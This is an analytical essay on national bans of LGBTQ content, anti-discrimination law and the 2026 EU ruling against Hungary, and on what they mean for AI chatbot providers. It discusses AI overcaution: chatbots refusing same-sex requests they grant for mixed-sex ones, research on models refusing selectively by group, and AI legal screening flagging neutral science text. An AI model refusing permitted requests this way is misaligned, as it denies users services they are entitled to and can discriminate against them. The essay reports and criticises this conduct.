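# Bans on LGBTQ content where one jurisdiction's prohibition is another's protected right

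## The conflict between bans and protections

On 21 April 2026 the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that Hungary had broken EU law with a 2021 act that, in the name of child protection, restricted content portraying or promoting homosexuality or gender transition. The court found that the act stigmatised and marginalised LGBTI+ people, according to its press release, *Values of the European Union* (2026). On the same day a Moscow court fined Character Technologies, the American developer of the chatbot app Character.AI, a total of 7.5 million roubles after finding it guilty of LGBT propaganda and of failing to remove information that Russia bans, according to Interfax's *Суд в Москве оштрафовал американского разработчика ИИ на 7,5 млн рублей*.

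The two rulings belong to opposite legal traditions. Some states forbid portraying or promoting the lives of lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and queer (LGBTQ) people, and others forbid discriminating against them. In December 2019 ILGA World, a federation of LGBTQ organisations that tracks such laws, counted at least 34 UN member states with legal restrictions on expression about sexual orientation and gender. It also counted 57 with broad protection from discrimination based on sexual orientation, covering jobs, education, health care, and goods and services. GCN's *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew for first time* (2026) reports that the federation's count of countries limiting LGBTQ expression had reached at least 63 by 2026. Part of that rise may come from wider counting, but part certainly comes from new laws. ILGA World's *Pride Month* (2026) lists Kazakhstan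 and Belarus among the states that adopted bans in the preceding year.

A country can have both bans and protections, and its laws can change. Botswana protected employees from discrimination based on sexual orientation in 2010, nearly a decade before its High Court decriminalised consensual same-sex conduct, according to Outright International's *Comprehensive Nondiscrimination Laws for LGBTIQ People* (2026). In October 2026, under a new government, Hungary's parliament voted to remove the provisions that the previous government had defended in court.

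An *LGBTQ content ban* is a law that forbids portraying, promoting or approving of same-sex relationships or gender transition, to minors or to everyone. One clause of Hungary's "child protection" law combined such a ban with a different kind of rule. Watermark Out News' *Hungarian lawmakers approve bill to remove anti-LGBTQ+ provisions from 'child protection' law* (2026) quotes the clause, which kept from under-18s both advertising that depicts sexuality "in a gratuitous manner" and advertising that "propagates or portrays" homosexuality, sex change or an identity that diverges from a person's sex at birth. The first rule would cover a lurid underwear poster regardless of who appeared in it. The second depends on who is shown, so it could cover a photograph of two fathers at breakfast even though the photograph has no sexual content. Only the second rule is an LGBTQ content ban. Wells (2026)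 reports in *Hungary votes to scrap anti-LGBTQ+ restrictions introduced under Viktor Orbán* that the amendments of October 2026 drop this rule and instead target material that can "seriously impair" a child's development.

A *propaganda law* is a Russian-style ban on LGBTQ content that punishes "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations". The article of Russian law used to fine Character.AI also covers propaganda for sex change and for refusing to have children.

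The *anti-discrimination floor* is the minimum of equal treatment that a legal system guarantees regardless of the majority's morals. A legislature may exceed this minimum but may not go below it merely because most voters disapprove of the people concerned. The level of protection and the groups covered vary considerably between countries.

### Why an AI provider is in a harder position than a broadcaster

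Television channels also have to deal with these laws, but their editors can watch a film before it airs. They can cut a scene for one country or move the whole film to eleven at night, and a lawyer can review the result. An AI provider has no finished work to review, because its chatbot composes each answer only after a user asks for it, and the same model may be answering people in Budapest, Moscow and Toronto within the same second. The provider can try *localization*, which means changing an AI system's behaviour for one country's language, law or culture, but it has to do this in advance, for requests that nobody at the company has read.

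A chatbot can discriminate by what it writes, as a broadcaster can by what it airs, but it can also discriminate by declining to write. A channel that never shows a gay couple has not turned away any particular viewer, whereas a chatbot refuses a specific person's request. Suppose Anna asks for a wedding toast, and the chatbot would write one for Anna and Peter but declines to write one for Anna and Petra. Anna has been denied a service, and the only difference between the two requests is the person she is marrying. Two such requests, identical except that one concerns LGBTQ people and the other does not, form a *matched pair*.

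There is some evidence that models refuse unevenly. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with harmful prompts about different groups and measured the share of replies for each group that were refusals, partial refusals or compliance. Models often refused at higher rates when the prompts were about historically marginalised groups, including transgender men and women, and complied most when they were about men or women in general. This shows that the chance of a refusal can depend on which group a request names. Because the prompts were harmful, it does not show that a model would refuse Anna's request for a toast, and refusing more readily to write abuse about transgender people may even protect them.

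Mistakes can also come from an *output filter*, a separate check that blocks or replaces a model's answer before the user sees it. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined a similar system, an imagined moderation model that removes "sexually explicit" images from social media. They worried that such systems associate queerness with sexual deviancy, and they thought the most consequential stage was defining the problem, which includes who decides what "sexually explicit" means and by whose norms. They also expected people to censor themselves once they had learned to anticipate removal. Four people's concerns about an imagined system don't show how often these problems occur, but the worry about definitions is a good one. A company that intends to filter only gratuitous sexuality may, through a careless definition, end up filtering images based on who is in them,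 and so ban LGBTQ content even though no law requires it.

### The universal core and a tempting shortcut

Some AI researchers hope to overcome national differences by finding moral values that people everywhere share. A *universal core* is a small fixed set of moral rules meant to govern an AI system in every culture, with local variation above it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes something similar. It argues that a global AI system cannot assume a single moral doctrine without reproducing cultural hegemony at scale, but that this does not require absolute relativism, because organisations can anchor their systems to values that recur in many cultures, such as bodily and psychological safety, the ability to form relationships and the exercise of agency. A survey, *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), likewise calls for researchers to identify a foundational moral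 consensus and build a general ethical baseline on it. It draws in part on Moral Foundations Theory, which traces human morality to five innate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

Lists like these are hard to object to, partly because they are so abstract. Two parents may both value the ability to form relationships and still disagree about whether a fourteen-year-old should read a story in which two boys form one. Fairness and sanctity are both among the five foundations, but the list alone does not settle which should yield when one reader's sense of fairness conflicts with another's sense of sanctity. *Positive Alignment* acknowledges that where values are fundamentally opposed, designing an AI system becomes "an inescapable exercise in normative choice".

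A provider can seem to avoid the choice by putting the prohibitions of every country and culture into the core. The result is a *union of prohibitions*, a rule set that forbids everything that at least one jurisdiction or culture forbids. This is attractive because nobody at the company has to rank one people's morals above another's, and if the system gives no answer wherever anyone might object, it seems that no one will have anything to object to.

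A cooking assistant that followed all the world's dietary rules at once would give no recipes containing pork, which Judaism and Islam forbid, or beef, which many Hindus avoid. It would also exclude alcohol, as well as onions and potatoes, because Jains avoid root vegetables. A Bavarian who wanted to make roast pork with dumplings would get no help, although none of his own rules forbid it. This is *over-restriction*, which means blocking legitimate uses while some course of action still breaks no rule. The assistant would be a poor product, but its refusals would cause the provider no legal difficulty, because nobody has a legal claim to a recipe for roast pork. Blasphemy taboos combine in much the same way. A system that declines to joke about any religion will disappoint comedians, but the provider can accept that.

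*Position* (2025), a paper about health-related answers from language models, argues that overly cautious answers are unethical and dangerous, and that even safety looks different in different places. A provider that applies every jurisdiction's prohibitions everywhere therefore makes its answers less useful and sometimes harms its users' health. But the provider can keep adding prohibitions without breaking any rule, as long as it can still safely refuse to answer.

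Refusing to produce LGBTQ content may itself be an offence. Unlike the pork rule, which sorts recipes by their ingredients, a rule against portraying same-sex couples sorts requests by the kind of people in them, and dozens of states prohibit denying goods and services because of sexual orientation. If a provider puts the Russian prohibition into its core and applies it worldwide, Anna in Toronto is refused her toast for the sort of reason that anti-discrimination law exists to rule out.

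The bans also affect people's safety and standing, which dietary rules mostly do not. A United Nations report concludes that such restrictions violate rights both by unfairly limiting them and by contributing to a hostile environment that generates violence and discrimination by private persons. It lists the portrayal of LGBT people as a threat to children among the pejorative rationales for such laws. Defenders of the bans would also resist the comparison with food, but for a different reason. Hungary's government relied on the best interests of the child and on parents' right to have their children taught according to their own convictions. Someone who accepts that defence will group such content with violent films rather than with pork. The two sides disagree about whether the prohibition protects anyone, and comparing it with more prohibitions cannot resolve that.

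A *collision* is a case in which every available response, including refusal, breaks some rule. The cooking assistant never faces one because it can always decline, but the toast might create one. A provider could try to avoid the collision through *equal refusal*, which means refusing both requests in a matched pair, so that neither Anna and Petra nor Anna and Peter get a toast. Whether that is enough depends on what the provider owes its users, and therefore on what "right" means here.

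### Liberties, rights against the state and private duties

The word "right" has more than one meaning, though people use it for both a right to read gay fiction and a right to equal treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* sets out a widely accepted analysis that goes back to the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918). One of its elements is the privilege, which some writers call a liberty. A person has a privilege to do something if and only if she has no duty not to do it. In this sense, anyone who finds a shell on the beach has a right to pick it up. Another element is the claim. A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer owes them to her.

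Suppose a novelist has written a love story about two women. If no law forbids the book, she has a *liberty* to publish it, and the state may not stop her as the law stands. If she has only a liberty, parliament can end it by passing a ban. A *right against the state* protects her better because it gives the state a duty to her, perhaps to leave the book alone or to treat it as it treats other love stories, and a court can enforce that duty even after parliament has voted. The Hungarian case, in which the defendant was a member state, involved rights of this sort.

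Neither the liberty nor the right against the state obliges a printer to take the manuscript or an AI provider to help write it. Only a *private duty*, a duty that the law places on a company or another private party, can do that. The usual form is a rule that businesses may not deny customers a service because of their sexual orientation. Outright International, which campaigns for such rules, argues in a brief that they should cover private entities as well as governments. A legislature can also impose the duty and then exempt people from it. According to the same brief, the Dominican Republic's 2025 penal code makes discriminatory refusals of goods and services a crime but provides that no discrimination has occurred where the provider refuses on grounds of conscience or religion.

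Whether an AI company can legally apply one country's ban everywhere depends on whether other countries merely permit the banned content or also forbid companies to discriminate against it. Suppose one country bans a love story about two women, and a second leaves everybody free to write it. A chatbot that refuses the story in both countries breaks no law in either, but it restricts writers in the second country unnecessarily. Suppose instead that the second country forbids companies to refuse this story while supplying the same one about a man and a woman. A company that follows the first country's ban everywhere, refusing only the story about two women, then breaks the second country's law.

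## What bans on LGBTQ content forbid and how they are enforced

A company has to know what a country's ban requires before it can work out whether it may follow that ban elsewhere. Russia's ban is the best place to start because other governments have borrowed its language, and more than a decade of rulings shows how broadly courts can interpret a few words in a statute.

### How the Russian ban grew

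Russia's ban began in the regions. In 2006 the regional parliament of Ryazan, south-east of Moscow, prohibited "public actions aimed at promoting homosexuality" to minors, with fines for individuals of up to 2,000 roubles (about €20), according to the Danish Immigration Service and Danish Refugee Council's *Russia* (2026), a report for asylum officials. More than a dozen other regions followed. In 2013 the federal parliament extended the ban nationwide by adding Article 6.21 to the Code of Administrative Offences, which covers offences less serious than crimes. Individuals could now be fined up to 100,000 roubles, and organisations up to a million, for directing "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relationships" at minors. In its legal analysis *Russia* (2013), the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 had asked the upper house and the president to reject the bill.

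The Constitutional Court defined "propaganda" in 2014, because parliament had not, when it upheld the article against a complaint by three citizens. It reasoned that the legislature had to balance the interests of all members of Russian society, according to *Judgment of the Constitutional Court of 23 September 2014 № 24-П*, a summary by the Moscow university HSE. The court described propaganda as the deliberate and uncontrolled spreading of information that can harm health or moral development, for example by giving minors "distorted perceptions of the social equivalence of traditional and non-traditional sexual relationships". Under the ruling, neutral information in an educational, artistic or historical context remained legal, and teachers, doctors and psychologists could discuss the subject with children if they did not try to shape the children's preferences.

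In December 2022 parliament extended Article 6.21 to propaganda aimed at adults and to propaganda promoting sex change. It also added Article 6.21.2, which prohibits giving minors information that merely "demonstrates" non-traditional relationships or could make them want to change sex. A biology teacher who had relied on the neutral-information exception in 2014 could no longer safely do so with a class of fifteen-year-olds. In July 2023 parliament banned gender transition itself, both the medical treatment and the change of documents. A year later it added the promotion of childlessness to Article 6.21.

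The largest step came on 30 November 2023, when a single judge of Russia's Supreme Court designated the "international LGBT movement" an extremist organisation. Shashkov (2025), in *How Far Will Russia’s Wartime Anti-LGBTQ+ Campaign Go?*, recounts that the Justice Ministry had filed its request two weeks earlier and that the hearing lasted four hours behind closed doors. The judge had previously decided mostly land and property disputes. According to an explanation that emerged weeks later, the movement arose in the United States in the 1960s and had about 300 representatives in sixty Russian regions.

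No such organisation exists. It has no members, office or charter, so nobody can show that they don't belong to it. A person accused of joining a real banned party can at least point out that the party never admitted them. The ruling also increased the possible penalties, because extremism can be prosecuted under the Criminal Code as well as punished with fines.

### The wording of Article 6.21

Under Article 6.21, spreading information or taking public action counts as propaganda if the purpose is to make non-traditional relationships attractive, impose information that arouses interest in them, or create a distorted idea that they are socially equivalent to traditional ones. The same tests apply to information and actions about sex change or refusing to have children.

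The social equivalence clause is the most unusual part. Courts treat the idea that the two kinds of relationship are equal as a distortion in itself, though the word "distorted" might leave room for an accurate idea of equivalence. In 2023 a St Petersburg court held a streaming service liable for the film *Game of Keys*. Citizens' Watch and Sphere Foundation, two Russian human rights groups, reproduce the reasoning in *Judicial harassment against LGBT+ under the 'propaganda' law in Russia* (2024), their study of 64 court decisions. The court relied on an expert opinion that the film shows people in same-sex relationships living ordinary, normal lives and being successful enough to serve as role models. The objection was that the film made their relationships seem equivalent to the union of a man and a woman, and it did not have to urge anyone to do anything for the service to be liable.

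A good wedding toast for Anna and Petra, the couple from the previous section, is warm and a little sentimental. If a chatbot writes it exactly as it would for Anna and Peter, it conveys that the two marriages have equal worth, and that equal treatment is evidence of the offence under the clause.

Guidance from Roskomnadzor, the state agency that supervises the media and the internet, is similarly broad. Its February 2023 criteria for banned online material include forming "a positive image" of people in non-traditional relationships and expressing approval of such relationships. Material can meet either criterion without mentioning sex.

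In principle, Article 6.21 covers promotion, while Article 6.21.2 covers portrayal to minors. Komkova and Toguzaeva (2025), in *Prohibition of Gender Transition Propaganda in Russian Legislation*, explain that propaganda must aim to impose an idea, whereas the offence involving minors covers descriptions and images even without that aim. The courts apply this distinction inconsistently. They usually treat films on streaming services as demonstration to minors, but a St Petersburg court classified a music video by the singer Sergey Lazarev as propaganda. The video showed several female couples and, in one shot, two women's hands with wedding rings.

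Another case concerned a children's book about a pigeon named Gennady. A woman had borrowed it for her daughter and objected to its content, and the Moscow City Court upheld a penalty under the provision that protects adults. When the publisher asked for an expert assessment of whether the book was suitable for children, the court replied that this was unnecessary because the case did not concern children's interests.

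Both articles can apply to anyone who writes online. The social networks in the study, VKontakte and YouTube, did not let authors restrict posts by age, so a post meant for adults could also count as information given to minors. Citizens' Watch and Sphere Foundation conclude that even neutral online publication about LGBTQ people has become illegal.

### Which act brings which penalty

Article 6.21 sets a basic penalty and higher ones for cases where the audience includes minors or the offender uses the mass media or the internet, as nearly every company does. Foreigners can also face up to 15 days' detention and expulsion from Russia, according to Memorial Centre's *The State Duma passed a law banning childlessness propaganda* (2024). The extremism ruling added a separate scale of penalties. The table shows both, using the figures in the Danish report.

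| Act | Provision | Penalty for a person | Penalty for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, basic rate | Administrative Code, Art. 6.21 | 50,000–100,000 roubles | 800,000–1 million roubles, or suspension for up to 90 days |
| Propaganda, highest rate | Administrative Code, Art. 6.21 | Up to 400,000 roubles | Up to 5 million roubles |
| Displaying an extremist symbol, such as a rainbow flag | Administrative Code, Art. 20.3 | 1,000–2,000 roubles, up to 15 days' detention or up to 100 hours' labour | 10,000–50,000 roubles |
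| Displaying such a symbol again after a penalty | Criminal Code, Art. 282.4 | 600,000–1 million roubles, or up to 4 years in prison | None |
| Mass distribution of extremist materials | Administrative Code, Art. 20.29 | 1,000–3,000 roubles, or up to 15 days' detention | 100,000–1 million roubles, or suspension for up to 90 days |
| Taking part in an extremist organisation | Criminal Code, Art. 282.2 | 300,000–600,000 roubles, or 2–6 years in prison | None |
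| Organising an extremist organisation | Criminal Code, Art. 282.2 | 400,000–800,000 roubles, or 6–10 years in prison | None |

A company's staff can be imprisoned, which matters more to a manager who approves content than any fine in the table. In May 2025, security forces searched the homes of dozens of people who worked for Individuum and Popcorn Books, two imprints of Russia's largest publisher, Eksmo. Investigators charged three of them with organising the activities of an extremist organisation, allegedly by distributing books with LGBTQ themes, including a novel that had sold more than 250,000 copies. Each faces up to 12 years in prison.

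Readers have also been at risk since September 2025, when a new law began punishing people who deliberately search for extremist material online. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political prosecutions, told the Danish researchers that it expected the authorities to apply the law to LGBTQ material early on. When the researchers asked, the courts had not yet ruled on whether the law covers such material.

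### How wide the ban is in practice

There are few cases despite the severe penalties. Shashkov reports a Supreme Court figure of 214 administrative propaganda cases in 2024, in a country of more than 140 million people. Military censorship laws produced far more convictions. Shashkov expects the state to bring a few high-profile criminal cases a year, enough to keep people afraid, and doubts it will send thousands to prison.

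Counts of extremism cases also remain low, but they are hard to reconcile because some count people and others count cases, and Russian courts hold many extremism trials in secret. Journalists found 13 cases for 2024. The Danish report cites at least 20 people charged between January 2024 and June 2025, and Meduza's *Russia’s anti-LGBT crackdown is punishing homophobes too* (2026) refers to at least 14 criminal investigations since the ruling. Some of the known cases are severe, such as that of a doctor from Ulyanovsk with no public activism who received three and a half years for private messages about same-sex relationships.

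An ordinary citizen's chance of prosecution is therefore low, but a video service's is higher. Of the 64 decisions that Citizens' Watch and Sphere Foundation examined, 17 concerned streaming services and television channels that had shown films or videos. Another 17 concerned people's posts, five concerned advertisements for sexual services and two concerned private correspondence. The study covers only published decisions, so it can't show how common each kind of case is, but it does show that the courts' reasoning is fairly consistent.

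Prosecutors don't have to prove harm. When a defence lawyer asked how many minors had watched the films, a Moscow court said it didn't matter because the offence doesn't require any consequences. Judges rarely use proper expert evidence. They referred to expert reports in 18 cases, but the study found only two in which the report had probably met the legal requirements for a court examination. In most of the others, the judge relied on an "express" opinion or a similar document supplied by the prosecuting side. In the advertising cases, the courts didn't explain what made the advertisement propaganda.

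Because Russian officials have to prove so little, they have applied the law well beyond gay and transgender people. On Valentine's Day 2026, the Samara news site 63.RU published a light feature about parties for heterosexual swingers, which included a guest's claim that swinging strengthens families. A court fined the site's owner 1 million roubles, about $13,300, as Mediazona's *Opposed in meaning to marital fidelity* (2026) reports. Roskomnadzor had argued that partner swapping is opposed in meaning to marital fidelity, and the court agreed that the feature presented non-traditional relationships as attractive. The legal provision refers to "non-traditional" relations, so officials can apply it to any relationship they consider outside tradition.

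Opponents of LGBTQ rights have been fined under the law too. Vera Makeyeva, a pensioner from Kurgan, welcomed the ban on the "LGBT movement". Six months later a court fined her 1,500 roubles for old reposts of homophobic content that contained a rainbow flag. Vladimir Sugakov, another pensioner, was fined 100,000 roubles after posting a slideshow of Pride events set to a mocking song. A Polish Catholic priest who had spent 24 years in Russia added a rainbow flag to a post attacking his archbishop as too friendly to LGBTQ people. He was fined only 1,000 roubles but lost his residence permit as a result.

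Condemning LGBTQ people does not reliably protect a speaker from punishment in Russia, so the law is stricter than the common summary that people may mention LGBTQ lives only to condemn them. Officials looking for a forbidden symbol can find it as easily in a hostile post as in a friendly one, and the courts in these cases did not ask what the author meant.

### Fines on foreign platforms

Before the Character.AI ruling of April 2026, Russian authorities had already acted against foreign technology companies in cases that did not involve AI. In October 2022, two months before the ban was extended to adults, a Moscow court fined TikTok 3 million roubles for failing to delete LGBTQ material. In May 2025 a Moscow court fined Apple 7.5 million roubles on three charges of LGBT propaganda. In December 2025 Roskomnadzor blocked the gaming platform Roblox, citing extremist material and LGBT propaganda.

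Apple's 7.5 million roubles in fines come to roughly $100,000 at the April 2026 exchange rate, a negligible sum for the company. If fines were the only sanction, a large foreign platform could treat them as a cost of doing business. Blocking, however, cuts a platform off from the whole Russian market at once. The 2022 law also lets officials add web pages to the national register of prohibited information without first going to court.

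### Bans in other countries

Bans on LGBTQ content differ in whom they are meant to protect, what they forbid and how violations are punished. A ban that covers only minors leaves adults' access alone, at least if a service can tell who is an adult. A ban on promotion still allows some neutral description, but a ban on portrayal doesn't. Penalties include administrative fines, which a company may budget for, and prison sentences, which can't be treated as a business expense.

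| Country and law | Minors or everyone | Promotion or any portrayal | Fine or crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Articles 6.21 and 6.21.2 and the 2023 ruling | Everyone, with stricter rules for minors | Promotion to adults, any portrayal to minors | Both |
| Belarus, administrative code, amended 2026 | Everyone, with heavier penalties for minors | Promotion | Administrative fine, community work or detention |
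| Kazakhstan, law in force since January 2026 | Everyone | Promotion in the media, online and in public places | Administrative fine, with short detention for repeat offences |
| Kyrgyzstan, child protection law, amended 2023 | Minors | Promotion | Administrative fine |
| Georgia, family values law of 2024 | Everyone, with added rules for schools | Promotion, which the law calls "popularisation" | Mainly fines |
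| Bulgaria, school education law, amended 2024 | Pupils | Promotion "in any way", directly or indirectly | No penalty specified in the amendment |
| Saudi Arabia, Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 | Everyone | Any online material that offends religious values or public morals | Crime, up to 5 years in prison |
| Uganda, Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 | Everyone | Promotion | Crime, up to 20 years in prison |

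Bulgaria's ban is the narrowest of these. It applies to the education system, so it poses little risk to the provider of a general-purpose chatbot unless a school adopts the chatbot for lessons. Hungary's 2021 law also focused on minors, but it covered advertising and the media as well. Kazakhstan's penalties are light, but its law explicitly covers online platforms, so a provider cannot avoid it by staying out of schools.

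Saudi Arabia's cybercrime law does not mention LGBTQ people, so a company searching for bans by the word "homosexuality" would miss it. The law punishes material that offends public morals, and because Saudi law treats same-sex conduct as a crime, it could easily cover a friendly portrayal of a gay couple. Uganda's act explicitly makes promoting homosexuality a separate offence, and an organisation that commits it can be fined a billion shillings and lose its licence. Uganda's Constitutional Court upheld most of the act in April 2024.

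The bans also differ in whether they accompany a ban on gay sex. Uganda and Saudi Arabia forbid gay sex, and their speech rules help to enforce that prohibition. Russia legalised sex between men in 1993 and has not reversed this, but it restricts information about same-sex relationships. A Russian man may legally live with his boyfriend but may not publicly suggest that their relationship is as good as a heterosexual one. The legality of gay sex is therefore a poor guide for a provider checking whether a country bans LGBTQ content.

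### How sponsors justify the bans

Protecting children is the oldest justification. In 2014, Russia's Constitutional Court reasoned that minors are too young to evaluate information critically, so persuasion that an adult would dismiss could shape a child's development. The Moscow Times' *Russian Lawmakers Pass Expansion to ‘Gay Propaganda’ Ban* (2022) reports that when parliament passed the 2022 extension, its speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, presented the law as a defence of the young, and of Russia's future, against "the darkness spread by the United States and European states".

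Some sponsors of these bans focus on parents more than children, arguing that parents should decide when and how a child learns about sexuality, and that a school or television channel that raises the subject first takes that decision from them. Hungary's government made a version of this argument to the EU court. The argument has some force because parents can't monitor every screen their children see. But it supports warnings, age limits and parental controls at least as well as it supports a ban, and some parents would like their children to read about families with two mothers.

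Traditional values are the broadest justification. The President of the Russian Federation's *Указ Президента РФ от 09.11.2022 N 809* (2022) made preserving these values official state policy. The decree describes propaganda of non-traditional relationships as alien to the Russian people and destructive of the traditional family. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Vows to Defend 'Traditional Values' Against 'Gay Propaganda'* (2022), it also calls for urgent measures against threats from "the United States and other unfriendly foreign countries". Alexander Khinshtein, who wrote the 2022 amendments, said at the time that the war in Ukraine was also taking place "in people's minds".

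Judges referred to traditional values in 12 of the 64 decisions. One court in Kamchatka made the argument in terms of human rights, citing Article 29 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which allows limits on rights to meet "the just requirements of morality". Citizens' Watch and Sphere Foundation trace similar arguments to the Russian Orthodox Church. They object that such readings of human rights law leave out proportionality and the rule against discrimination.

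The last justification is demographic. Russia's 2021 National Security Strategy aims to strengthen the family and promote large families, and supporters of the bans regard same-sex relationships, sex change and deliberate childlessness as departures from that family model. This helps explain why one article of the code covers all three.

These arguments support different laws. A child's limited judgement is a reason to restrict what children see, but not what adults see. Yet after 2022 Russian courts kept using the Constitutional Court's definition, which was built around children, and applied it to adults. Only the arguments from tradition and demography could justify restricting what adults see, and they depend on the claim that the state may promote one way of life by hiding others. The trials don't test the claims of harm, because prosecutors don't have to show that anyone was harmed.

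### Why companies block more than the law requires

Galina Komkova and Ekaterina Toguzaeva, legal scholars at Saratov State University, support the Russian ban and call gender transition propaganda "inherently destructive". But like the law's opponents, they consider it vague, and they warn that it does not define its terms well enough for officials to apply it consistently. They think the rule on information that could make children want to change sex could cover a kindergarten show in which a male teacher dresses as a woman. They also ask whether magazine pictures of male models in make-up would count as propaganda, and whether a post could be illegal if it only reports that someone has changed gender, without offering an opinion. Under current law, they think the answer to such questions is probably yes.

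A company can estimate what this uncertainty costs. Suppose a streaming service earns 5,000 roubles a year from an old film with a gay subplot, and its lawyer puts the annual chance of a million-rouble fine at 2 per cent. The expected cost is 20,000 roubles a year, four times what the film earns, so the service will drop it even though a fine is unlikely. At the maximum fine of 5 million roubles, an annual chance of one in a thousand would be enough for the expected cost to equal the film's earnings. The company loses little by removing a legal film, because viewers rarely cancel a subscription over one missing title and cannot easily sue over it.

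Russian companies have largely responded to these incentives by censoring themselves. After the raids on Individuum and Popcorn Books, publishers recalled books with LGBTQ themes or told distributors to pulp them. Shashkov reports that the streaming platform Amediateka cut almost four hours from *Game of Thrones*. Courts did not have to order each cut, because Roskomnadzor had told video services to check their own libraries and remove propaganda. The companies therefore did much of the censor's work, and they had more to lose from leaving a scene in than from taking it out.

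In one extreme case, the Russian popular science journal *Batrachospermum* translated a book about the sexual lives of animals, and its publisher demanded changes before releasing it. According to the journal's editor, Viktor Kovylin, as reported by Novaya Gazeta Europe, the publisher objected to neutral descriptions of same-sex behaviour in animals and of hermaphrodite snails, slugs and flatworms, because the text expressed no disgust or criticism. It also objected to descriptions of the organs that spiders and octopuses use to transfer sperm, as "propaganda of non-traditional genitalia". Kovylin said the publisher had used AI for the legal analysis and his team would have to contest the result or rewrite "half the book".

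This is one editor's account, and neither the publisher's name nor the book's title is public. It is still a plausible picture of what happens when a company uses software to enforce a vague ban. The program flags anything that resembles the forbidden category, and the author then has to show that material about a flatworm doesn't break the ban, when a human lawyer might have cleared it immediately.

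An AI provider is under the same pressure on a larger scale. It must decide before any request arrives how much doubt is enough to block an answer, and the Russian penalties push it to block on less doubt. Even blocking on very little doubt would not make it safe, because a filter that removed every mention of gay and transgender people would still have passed the feature on heterosexual swingers.

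## What anti-discrimination and free-expression law requires

Russian courts upheld their country's ban, reasoning that portraying same-sex and heterosexual relationships as equal is a distortion. European judges who examined a similar ban in Hungary started from the opposite premise and ruled against the government on every ground the European Commission raised. Their ruling binds Hungary but places no duty on companies, so it only partly settles what the law requires of an AI provider.

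### Hungary's law of 2021

Hungary's parliament passed Act LXXIX in June 2021. Its title refers to stricter measures against convicted paedophiles, the bill's original purpose. Metro Weekly's *Hungary Removes Anti-LGBTQ Provisions From Orbán-Era Law* reports that politicians from Fidesz, then prime minister Viktor Orbán's party, added a ban on promoting homosexuality and gender transition to minors.

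Hungary's parliament wrote its restriction on LGBTQ content into several statutes, so it covered television, advertising, bookshops and schools. The education rule, quoted in Magyar Nemzet's *Pár órával azután, hogy elfogadták az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt* (2026), barred lessons about sexuality from aiming to promote homosexuality, sex change or an identity that departs from a person's sex at birth. Shops had to wrap books in foil if they contained LGBTQ content. In 2023 a government office fined the bookshop chain Líra 12 million forints for selling *Heartstopper*, a graphic novel about two schoolboys who fall in love, without the wrapping.

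Parliament extended the ban from books to public gatherings on 18 March 2025, when it amended the law on public assembly, according to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026). The amendment, published in the official gazette, Magyar Közlöny, requires the authorities to forbid any gathering that breaches section 6/A of the Child Protection Act, which contained the main ban, or that displays an essential element of the content banned there. The authorities could therefore stop adults from holding a Pride march because of a rule about what children may see.

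### How the Court of Justice reasoned

The Commission, which enforces EU law against member states, took Hungary to the Court of Justice in December 2022. Watermark Out News reports that sixteen member states eventually joined the case. CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms, reports that the court's Advocate General concluded in June 2025 that Hungary's law rested on a value judgment that gay and transgender lives are not equal in value or status to other lives. The Advocate General is an independent adviser whose opinion doesn't bind the judges. The Russian statute's clause on social equivalence openly states the value judgment that the Advocate General found implicit in Hungary's law.

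In Case C-769/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union, sitting as a full court, first considered the freedom to provide services, according to its press release of 21 April 2026. EU law protects that freedom, and a rule that stops broadcasters or websites from showing certain content to under-18s limits it. Hungary therefore had to justify the restriction.

The judges accepted that both aims Hungary relied on, the child's best interests and parents' convictions, can in principle justify restricting services. Where the EU has no common rules, each state also has latitude to decide which content is likely to harm minors. Hungary could, for example, be stricter than Denmark about violence or nudity without having to show that Denmark was wrong.

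But a state must use that latitude consistently with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination based on sex or sexual orientation. Hungary's law failed this requirement because it presumed that any portrayal of homosexuality or gender transition harms children, "whatever its specific content". Suppose a channel wants to show two cartoons in which a knight rescues and marries someone, a princess in one and a prince in the other. The Hungarian law restricts only the second cartoon, even if officials find nothing frightening or sexual in it. The judges called this direct discrimination and held that it reveals a preference for some identities and orientations at the expense of others.

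The Charter normally lets a government limit a right if the limit is proportionate, which a court decides by weighing the benefit against the intrusion. Every limit must also respect the *essence* of the right, meaning the core without which the right would be empty. The judges found that Hungary had violated the essence of the ban on discrimination, so no benefit could justify the law, and better studies of child development would not have made a rule of this form lawful.

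The court added that states can adequately protect minors from unsuitable programmes without discriminating directly on grounds of sex or sexual orientation. An age filter, for example, can keep sexually explicit stories from a twelve-year-old whether the couples in them are gay or straight, and nothing in the ruling suggests that such a filter would be unlawful.

The Commission won on four separate grounds:

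- **Services.** The law breached the freedom to provide and receive services in the EU treaties, along with three directives, on electronic commerce, on services and on audiovisual media.
- **Charter rights.** It interfered with the prohibition of discrimination, private and family life, freedom of expression and human dignity. The judges objected to the act's title, too, because it associated LGBTQ people with convicted paedophiles and so encouraged hateful conduct towards them.
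- **The EU's founding values.** Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union lists values such as dignity, equality and respect for minorities. For the first time in a case against a member state, the court found a separate breach of that article.
- **Data protection.** The act widened access to criminal records of sexual offences against children without defining precisely who could see them and under what conditions.

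The data protection ground doesn't concern LGBTQ content. The services ground has the most direct commercial value to an AI company, since it treats a national content ban as an obstacle to cross-border business that the state must justify. A provider can use this ground against Hungary, but Anna can't use it against the provider.

### Objections to the ruling

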